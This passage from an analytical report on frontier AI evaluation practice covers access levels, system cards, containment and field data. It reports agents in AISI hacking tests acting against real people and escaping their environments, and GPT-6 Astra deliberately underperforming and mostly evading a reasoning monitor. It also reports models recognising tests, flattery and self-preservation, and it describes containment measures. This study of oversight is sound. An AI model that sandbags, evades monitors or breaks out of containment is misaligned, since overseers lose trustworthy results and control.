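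Joint tests let institutes share expertise and notice each other's mistakes, but they are weak evidence that separate teams would reach the same result. Two institutes that plan an evaluation together may overlook the same problems. A stronger check would be for each to test the same model on the same tasks without seeing the other's results.

Even then, small technical choices can make results differ. The Network's best-practice document, which draws on its members' work, identifies several:

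- Companies that host the same model may allow different lengths of text or use quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save computing power. The model's capabilities can differ materially as a result.
- A model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, because the host processes requests in batches.
- A language model that grades answers may be biased or inconsistent, so testers need to compare its marks with human ones.

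Results also depend on how testers combine repeated attempts. On AISI's 32-step range, the average success rates were 30 percent for Mythos Preview, 60 percent for its later checkpoint and 30 percent for GPT-5.5. All three would pass if one success in ten attempts were enough, but only the later checkpoint would pass if more than half the attempts had to succeed. Each way of reporting the same runs is correct, but measures something different.

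According to Raconteur, developers have complained that the UK and US methods aren't standardised. Common methods would make scores easier to compare, but if every institute used the same poor prompt, they would all get a score that was too low. The Network wants the same marking criteria for every model, but accepts that prompts may have to differ when testers are looking for each model's best performance.

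The clearest known disagreement is between AISI and OpenAI, whose tests ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. Their scenarios also differed, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the testers. Exchanging scenarios would help them find out.

### What the guidance asks of testers

NIST AI 800-2 is the US standards agency's guidance on automated tests of language models. The Network published a document in July 2026 to complement it, mainly for evaluators outside the companies. Neither is a law. The Network takes three design principles from NIST: comparability between models, external validity (results that hold in real use) and cost control.

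The Network wants evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose a test, and to inspect the questions by hand where possible. They should calculate how many questions they need and report the uncertainty in their results. They should keep complete logs, with the exact version of the model and the code, so that another team can trace or repeat a result. If a model mentions that it is being tested, evaluators should report this and discuss how it might affect the findings.

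These are sound practices, and several would have helped to prevent failures described earlier, such as the faulty questions in SWE-bench Verified. But the Network sets no maximum error or minimum number of runs, so two evaluators could follow its advice and still produce results of very different precision. The EU code is somewhat firmer, requiring companies that sign it to show that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

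The Network's document also leaves out much of the testing that matters most for serious harm. It covers existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and excludes tests of agents, propensities, safeguards and human uplift, as well as the interpretation of results. The Network says many of the practices also apply to agents, and refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and METR's protocol for guidance on the additional problems of harnesses and sandboxes. Evaluators using AISI's 32-step range would need that extra guidance.

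In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed five questions that the Network had not settled:

- Should every evaluation start from a risk model, which is an account of how the measured skill could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money, staff and time are short?
- Which methods and results should they publish, and which might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability?
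- How much freedom should a standard report template allow?
- How should they test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone?

The July document adds the question of whether cheaper versions of a test, run with less computing power, can count as good practice. This especially affects outside evaluators, because they have less money than developers and results on AISI's hacking tests kept improving with larger budgets. Evaluators also have no settled way to measure evaluation awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

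The most serious gap for decision-makers is the lack of agreement on risk models. Testers can report that an AI model completed 32 steps of a simulated attack, but governments have no agreed way to work out how much more likely a real attack has become.

### How much outside testers can see

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including the one before it. They see these levels as matching the standards in the EU code, though the code can be read in other ways.

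| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, versions without safety training, option to switch filters off | System prompt, tools, list of safeguards, broad outline of training topics | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, probabilities of each token, filter responses | Detailed account of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
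| AL3 | Full access to internal signals, custom training methods | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the tests |

Deeper access to a model can save a lot of testing. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a dangerous one-token answer. A tester who sees only the answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, while one who can see the probability of each token would find the same risk in a single query. The advantage is smaller for long tasks, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on how the tools respond.

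Access to a model's internal signals can help testers find hidden behaviour or deliberate underperformance. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full internal access on a closed model. Most could only send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. When METR tested an OpenAI model, for example, the company said that METR's findings did not contradict its own, but METR could not verify this.

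Time is often the main constraint on outside evaluators. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo later had three days with GPT-6 Astra. In that time, testers can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a leak of successful attacks on its safeguards would help criminals. Longer tests take up staff time and may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, limiting each tester's permissions and recording what testers do. They consider AL2 already within reach. That seems reasonable for large institutes with good security, but small evaluators may struggle to meet the same requirements.

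More time can create another problem, because the developer may change the model or its safeguards while outsiders are testing them. In the spring of 2026, AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Developers often repair such faults shortly before release, but AISI could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards. If outsiders can't test the repaired version, the public has only the developer's word that the repair worked. A short retest of the final version would be more useful here than extra weeks with an early one.

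### Realism against containment

The more closely a hacking test resembles a real attack, the more harm it can do if something goes wrong. AISI gave agents internet access in some tests because real attackers have it. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one such test had acted against real people and organisations, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) announced that most testing could resume. With support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. Testers must now justify internet access, which they previously granted by default.

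These changes address weaknesses that AISI found in its own tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, nobody had specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people, and the monitoring was not designed to follow tests in real time. AISI also thought that nearly impossible tasks might have pushed the agents towards more "creative" methods.

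Cutting internet access may make a model look less capable than it is, because the model can't look up a newly discovered flaw or download a tool as a real attacker could. But internet access can also inflate a score, since some models have used it to find published solutions. Testers could estimate both effects by running harmless tasks with and without access and checking the transcripts for copied answers.

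A simulated internet is safer, but its flaws can reveal to an agent that it is being tested, as they sometimes did to Astra in AISI's supply-chain simulation. AISI warns that an agent that recognises a test might deliberately underperform. Stricter containment could therefore make capability tests less realistic and propensity tests less informative.

On 16 October, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposed a middle course in ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises them. Agents would reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. Operators would also plant "canaries", which give a warning if an agent gets outside its limits. They would restart a halted test only once senior leaders accepted the risk.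 An approved list could let an agent read software manuals but not post on public sites, which would preserve some of the realism.

Anthropic also paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks in the summer. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes the classifier Anthropic then introduced. If a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This safeguard is sensible but complicates scoring. Ending a run early hides what the model would have done next, and counting the run as a failure may understate the model's skill. Evaluators should report such runs separately.

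Containment is becoming more important because the danger now starts before release. AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) that risks now emerge during development and that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. By the time an outside team receives a nearly finished model, the developer may already have trained it with access to tools and used it internally. AISI wants to help industry develop better practices that could later inform formal standards, without seeking to impose requirements. Charnock and colleagues' lowest level of access already includes versions saved during training, so developers could let outsiders start testing much earlier without granting more intrusive access.

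## What developers report about their own and each other's models

Most of what the public learns about tests of a new model, including many run by outsiders, comes from the developer's system card. A card typically names the dangerous-capability tests, compares the model's scores with those of earlier models or human experts, and states whether the model has reached one of the company's thresholds. Developers choose what to include. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the adoption of such documents as uneven.

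### Two system cards on biological weapons

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. For biology, both companies use a lower level for help with known weapons (High at OpenAI, CB-1 at Anthropic) and an upper level for help with novel ones (Critical at OpenAI, CB-2 at Anthropic). Each company treated its model as having reached the lower level but not the upper one.

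For the lower level, OpenAI reports four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. Astra refused to answer some questions, so its scores depend on how testers count refusals. The table gives three versions of each score, in percent. OpenAI reports the first and third, and we calculated the second, assuming that refused questions scored zero in the first.

| Test | Expert mark | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals count as successes |
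|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31 | 55.8 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (108 questions) | 54 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80 | 63.3 | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | 36.4 | 48.4 | 57.0 | 63.5 |

OpenAI uses the last column because a refusal may hide knowledge that a user could still extract. On that basis, Astra beat the expert mark on three of the four tests. This scoring gives a sensible, cautious upper bound on what the model knows, but it makes scores hard to compare, since a model that refused every question would score 100 percent. The choice of column affects whether Astra beats the expert mark only on the tacit knowledge test, where the two reported scores imply that it refused about 16 of the 60 questions.

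Comparisons with the expert marks are uncertain because the samples are small. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI tested 12 scientists with PhDs and used their 80th percentile score as the mark. If the 12 were a random sample of such experts, there would be a 7 percent chance (0.8¹²) that none of them reached the true 80th percentile. Sampling error also affects ProtocolQA, the one test on which Astra fell short. Astra scored 45.4 percent on its 108 questions, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way, just enough to include the expert mark of 54 percent.

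OpenAI's case that Astra is below the upper level relies on four tests of biological prediction. In one, the model sees 5,000 labelled variants of a viral shell used in gene therapy and must predict how well 1,100 others will package. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Astra scored 0.528, below OpenAI's threshold of 0.600. The other three tests use unpublished laboratory data, which is good protection against contamination. For those three, OpenAI says that setting a threshold is difficult and that it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts.

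In its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic argues from a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. The new model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 because they limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. The comparison saves a lot of work if the assessment of Mythos 5.1 was sound, but any mistake in that assessment carries over to the assessment of Opus 5.5.

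Both companies also used outside testers. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with OpenAI's production filters off and had access to a "helpful-only" version, which developers train not to refuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as outside testers for that model. METR (2026) tested AI research skills, not biology, using five tasks over 10 business days, half the minimum time that Charnock and colleagues propose for their lowest level of access. METR called its evaluation preliminary and did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

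Readers also have to consider that a model might score low on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this covertly. The experiment shows that Astra can underperform when told to, but gives no reason to think it did so on the biology tests.

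### Which figures a reader can compare

The virology test is the best candidate for a comparison between companies. According to an Anthropic card quoted in TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, the major developers share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic reported a score of 57.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Astra scored 55.8 percent with refusals counted as failures, and scores higher than Mythos Preview if they aren't. Astra's score has a sampling error of about 5 points either way, so the two models are too close to rank however refusals are counted.

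SecureBio's result for Astra on this test was 57.8 percent, compared with OpenAI's headline figure of 63.1 percent. Much of the gap arises because SecureBio leaves out refused questions, which would lower OpenAI's result to about 60.2 percent. The remaining 2.4 points could easily be due to chance or to a different version of the model.

Leaving refusals out can also make a score unreliable. In a report on another unreleased model, SecureBio notes that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 percent of some biology test sets. If a model refused 90 percent of 322 questions, its score would depend on about 32 answers, with a margin of error of roughly 17 points. Those answers would probably come from the least sensitive questions.

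In cybersecurity, both companies use ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. ExploitBench is therefore saturated, and ExploitGym is more useful for comparing the strongest models. But using the same benchmark is not enough to make the companies' scores comparable. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists other details that a reader needs, such as the exact version of the model and the type of access.

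Readers can't make such comparisons for tests that only one developer runs, such as OpenAI's tacit knowledge questions. A statement that a model resembles its predecessor is also of little use to them without the predecessor's results. On AI research skills, Zvi Mowshowitz complained in a commentary on the Claude Opus 5 card that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" and that the company was relying on "vibes". For Opus 5.5, Anthropic again cites a judgement that the model is far from substituting for its researchers, along with internal measures of its pace of development.

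### Terminal-Bench 4.0 as a small test of agreement

Terminal-Bench 4.0 measures how well a model completes complex professional tasks on the command line (Help Net Security, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI*, 2026). Anthropic reports a score of 57.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own benchmark tests, reports about 60 percent. Anthropic had a commercial reason to prefer a low score for a competitor's model, so it is reassuring that the two scores differ by only about 2 points.

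However, both testers used the same tasks. If a tenth of those tasks had faulty grading, both scores would be wrong by a similar amount and would still agree. The comparison shows that two teams can get nearly the same score on one set of tasks, but it provides no evidence that the score is accurate.

The result is also weak evidence about private tests of dangerous capabilities. Anyone can run a public benchmark on a released model, and OpenAI would probably object if Anthropic published a badly wrong score for Astra. On a private biology test, hardly anyone outside the developer can notice an error. The developer may also have tested a version that doesn't refuse requests and that customers never receive. A program can usually check whether a command-line task is finished, but experts or other models often have to grade open-ended biology answers. The virology results are a more relevant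 check, and the published figures there differed by more than 5 points until we corrected for refusals.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own alignment tests on each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company gave the other access through its ordinary API and relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests. Most of the tests measured propensities, so the exchange did not check the companies' biology or hacking results.

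OpenAI tested whether the Claude models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts and schemed against their users. The Claude models did well at prioritising instructions but were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions without web access, they declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined much less often but gave more false answers. As with the biology scores, the ranking depends on whether a refusal counts as a failure. A company would prefer Claude's behaviour if it cared more about avoiding false statements than about getting more questions answered.

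Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight, mostly in simulated scenarios. It judged o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most of these measures, a finding that is especially credible because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including some about drugs and weapons. All the models except o3 showed some problem with flattery.

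Both companies warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. Each knew its own models better and had developed its tests while working with them, which could make those tests easier or harder for the other company's models. The scenarios were also artificial. The results were soon out of date, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 before they were published.

No repeat of the exchange appears to have been published as of early December 2026. That is a pity, since the exchange required only modest resources and a second round could have shown whether the two sets of tests agree over time.

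### Checklists for reporting

The most detailed proposal for a common reporting standard is STREAM, a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological risks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test addresses, how the test is built and graded, elicitation, the model's results, the human baseline, and the interpretation of the results. The criteria include giving an example question with an answer and stating what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

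Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored each criterion independently, and then all three settled disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The table shows how many of the applicable criteria each report at least partly met for its best-documented test.

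| Report | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Combining the best example of each practice from the three reports would have covered 16 of 23 criteria, 8 of them fully, so developers could improve a lot by copying each other. But no report covered the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or the conditions under which its conclusion would have been wrong.

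Some omissions in developers' reports changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI gave o3 and the older o1 the virology test in an easier format with a single correct option, and both scored 59 percent, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio required models to select every correct statement, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

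OpenAI's Astra card is better on both points. It uses SecureBio's harder format, describes the experts behind most of its baselines, and gives a threshold for each test. It is still vague about elicitation, which it describes as "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting". A card's length is a poor guide to how well it documents its tests. Mowshowitz found an earlier OpenAI card "stingy" next to Anthropic's much longer ones (Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*), but in Reed and colleagues' study, the best-documented tests from the two companies met the same number of criteria.

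The study's three authors all helped to write STREAM, and they accept that others could score the reports differently. The three reports they scored come from one season and may not represent later practice. STREAM measures only how well a developer describes a test, so a developer could meet every criterion with a test that has nothing to do with real weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum has published technical reports on capability assessments and on managing hazardous information. Reed and colleagues cite the Forum for the idea that a score below that of human experts can help rule out a risk. The Forum's members are the companies whose models are tested, so its reports are better evidence of what developers accept than of what outsiders need. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions of access, independence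 and transparency for outside evaluations.

METR's summary for Opus 5.5 shows why independence needs its own rules. METR states that it worked without pay and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could then review and edit before METR approved it. Readers can use this disclosure to allow for the company's influence, but they can't tell from it which sentences changed.

### What developers withhold

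Developers have reasons besides contamination to hold back details of their tests. A description of how testers got dangerous answers from a model could help someone repeat the method, and good elicitation techniques are commercially valuable. Anthropic publishes its main safety assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), in redacted form, with a section on the scope of the redactions.

McCaslin and colleagues answer with cases from other industries in which companies controlled the evidence about their own products. For example, the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and many patients faced a higher risk of heart disease. These cases show why a company's assurance is weak evidence when nobody can check it, though they don't suggest that AI developers are hiding similar results.

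Publishing a single example question would often help readers and would barely contaminate the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the name of the pathogen removed, as OpenAI did in 2024.

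When details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM recommends that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the report that the work was sound. This seems the best available compromise, but the body needs enough time and access, and the freedom to disagree. An institute that has a few days with a model can more easily confirm that a method exists than that it worked.

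Security does not justify withholding error rates or the rule for counting refusals, since neither would help an attacker. OpenAI's account of a test it has since retired, for example, includes detail that is both harmless and useful. The model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model found a variable with "single_true" in its name and inferred that only one would bind. Other developers can now search their own tests for similar clues.

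## Observation of models in real use and in incidents

Even a system card that describes every test in full can leave readers unsure whether the results predict what models later do in real work and on real networks. The direct way to find out is to compare the two. In 2026, evidence for this comparison came from detailed data OpenAI published on how its researchers use AI agents, METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and several hacking incidents in which models got outside their test environments.

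Such field data are harder to interpret than test scores. Researchers in a trial can assign tasks at random, but people at work give a model the jobs they expect it to do well and do the rest themselves. Real jobs rarely have a known correct answer, so someone has to judge afterwards whether the result was good enough. The companies also own the records and decide what to publish. Any of these can make a model look better or worse than it is.

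### Research tasks inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI reported how often agents working without human help complete the tasks its researchers give them. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

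Much of the fastest progress measured on benchmarks has been in programming, yet programming was among the agents' weakest areas at OpenAI. A likely reason is that a benchmark problem comes with a clear description and a test that determines whether the solution is accepted, while code inside a company has to fit a large private system and keep working there. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, which fits this explanation. The programming jobs at OpenAI may also have been harder.

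The success rates in OpenAI's September report depend on an "agentic classifier", an AI system that examines a task and decides how it turned out. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 20 of every 100 tasks were excluded this way and 46 percent of the other 80 succeeded, the true success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 37 to 57 percent. The classifier can also misjudge tasks whose outcome seems clear because, as TechRadar notes, work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

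Human help also affects the count. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The November figures cover what agents completed on their own, a stricter standard that is closer to what most capability tests measure.

The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for measuring progress. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents did only two kinds of work: monitoring training runs, where OpenAI gives a success rate of 79 percent, and writing code to run models, where it gives 25 percent. If monitoring grew from 10 to 40 percent of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from about 30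 to 47 percent even if the model did not improve.

The rise from 23 to 46 percent could instead understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks as the year went on, and the rise would be an understatement if those tasks were harder than earlier ones of similar length. Testing every new model on the same set of real tasks would remove this uncertainty, though models could then be trained on those tasks, as they are on any other benchmark.

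Both tests and reports from real use point to weak judgement in models. METR's tests in November found that models were weak at tasks such as designing a useful evaluation, and some OpenAI researchers said that agents lacked "research taste", according to Infobae. Those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that their main idea had started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These are a few people's recollections of their own work, but they suggest that the weakness may be shrinking.

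Infobae also reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 40 percent of the team's staff. A tool can be worth that much even if it fails half the time, provided that failures are easy to spot and the user can start again. The answers are therefore better evidence that the agents are useful than that they can work unsupervised.

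### Naam's comparison with the time horizon

Google has published a chart like OpenAI's, but it covers only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates from the two companies' data that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. Naam claims that benchmark-based estimates are 41 times as long as Google's real-use figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

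Naam extrapolates the benchmark side of that comparison. He converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon, using a rule of thumb that every five points double the horizon at 80 percent success. His ratios imply horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 hours for Google's. The longest METR-measured 80 percent horizon on his chart was 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Against that figure, the gaps shrink to about 15 and 27 times. These smaller ratios may understate the gaps, because Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model from early 2026 and the later models at OpenAI and Google might have done better on METR's tasks.

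The two sides also base their times on different people. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers on some of METR's own tasks. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long a task would take its own researchers, they should be much shorter than METR's for the same work. Dividing Naam's ratios by 5 to 18 reduces the gap to roughly 2 to 7 times at OpenAI and 2 to 8 times at Google. Dividing METR's measured horizon of 4 hours in the same way gives an expected horizon of 13 to 48 minutes for an expert. That range includes OpenAI's 16 minutes but not Google's 9.

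Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold and concludes that it can't explain the whole gap. That follows from his numbers, but the difference probably explains most of the gap. The human times in OpenAI's report are estimates, so OpenAI could narrow the uncertainty by timing some of its researchers on a random sample of the tasks.

An 80 percent horizon is also hard to derive from the two success rates above, because both are below 50 percent. If we place each group of tasks at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fit METR's type of curve to the two rates, we get the following rough horizons.

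| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 percent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result matches Naam's 16 minutes, but partly by luck, since he made an adjustment that this calculation leaves out. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the completion rate. If agents had completed 32 percent of the longer tasks in October instead of 35, the same method would give 28 minutes, and with 38 percent it would give less than 7.

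The growth in the table is more informative than the levels. The horizon at 50 percent success doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months for its own tasks. The horizon at 80 percent success hardly grew. Naam similarly notes that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern on METR's original suite. In both cases, models' ability to complete longer tasks some of the time improved much faster than their reliability on short tasks.

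One possible explanation is that some real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a vague request or a missing permission. These problems would lower the success rate even on short tasks, and a better model may not be able to fix them. Naam tried to adjust for some of them, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how common they are.

The direction of Naam's claim seems right, but his multiples are too large to take at face value. A company that wants to leave agents unsupervised should use its own records, not METR's chart.

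### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published less data than OpenAI, but it has shown much more to an outside team, METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team inside the company had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time members and held about 15 interviews between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to METR's list, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, the team also had data on unreleased models' scores, training compute, headcount, code output, spending on agents and staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

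METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on which models METR counted. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in a system card, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

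METR's overall estimate is that the pace doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate applies only to "well-specified tasks". METR said it might be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The study is weaker evidence about real use than METR's work inside the company might suggest, because its central number comes from benchmarks. It can't show whether benchmark scores predict useful research without a measure of research output that doesn't rely on the same tests.

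According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average, in informal Slack polls, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier research showing that such answers are badly calibrated.

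The 12-fold and twofold figures can both be true. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the extra progress, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. AI would have the same overall effect if it sped up 44 percent of the work twelvefold and left the rest unchanged. This is only an illustration, but it shows why a large gain for individuals may produce a much smaller one for the company.

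The 80 percent is METR's least certain figure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to it in late 2025. Naam mentions an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Naam also argues that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers combined.

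Readers can't settle these disputes, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and used that right heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

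Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he called this a trade-off, since publishing what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap". This argument is reasonable for training methods but less convincing for error margins or survey results, which wouldn't help a competitor much.

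METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team disagreed on some points and that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. News of rapid progress could attract investors, so an outside estimate is worth more than the company's own, even with most of the evidence missing. A separate METR paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

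The finding surprised many specialists. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a large speed-up, and Greenblatt had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's estimate is right, people who follow AI closely had underestimated how much models already contributed to research. They had mostly seen public models, while Anthropic's staff were using stronger ones.

### Open-world evaluations

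Company records cover many tasks in little detail. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) instead propose giving an agent one long task in the real world and studying closely what it does. They call this an open-world evaluation and have started a project, CRUX, to run such evaluations regularly. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA.

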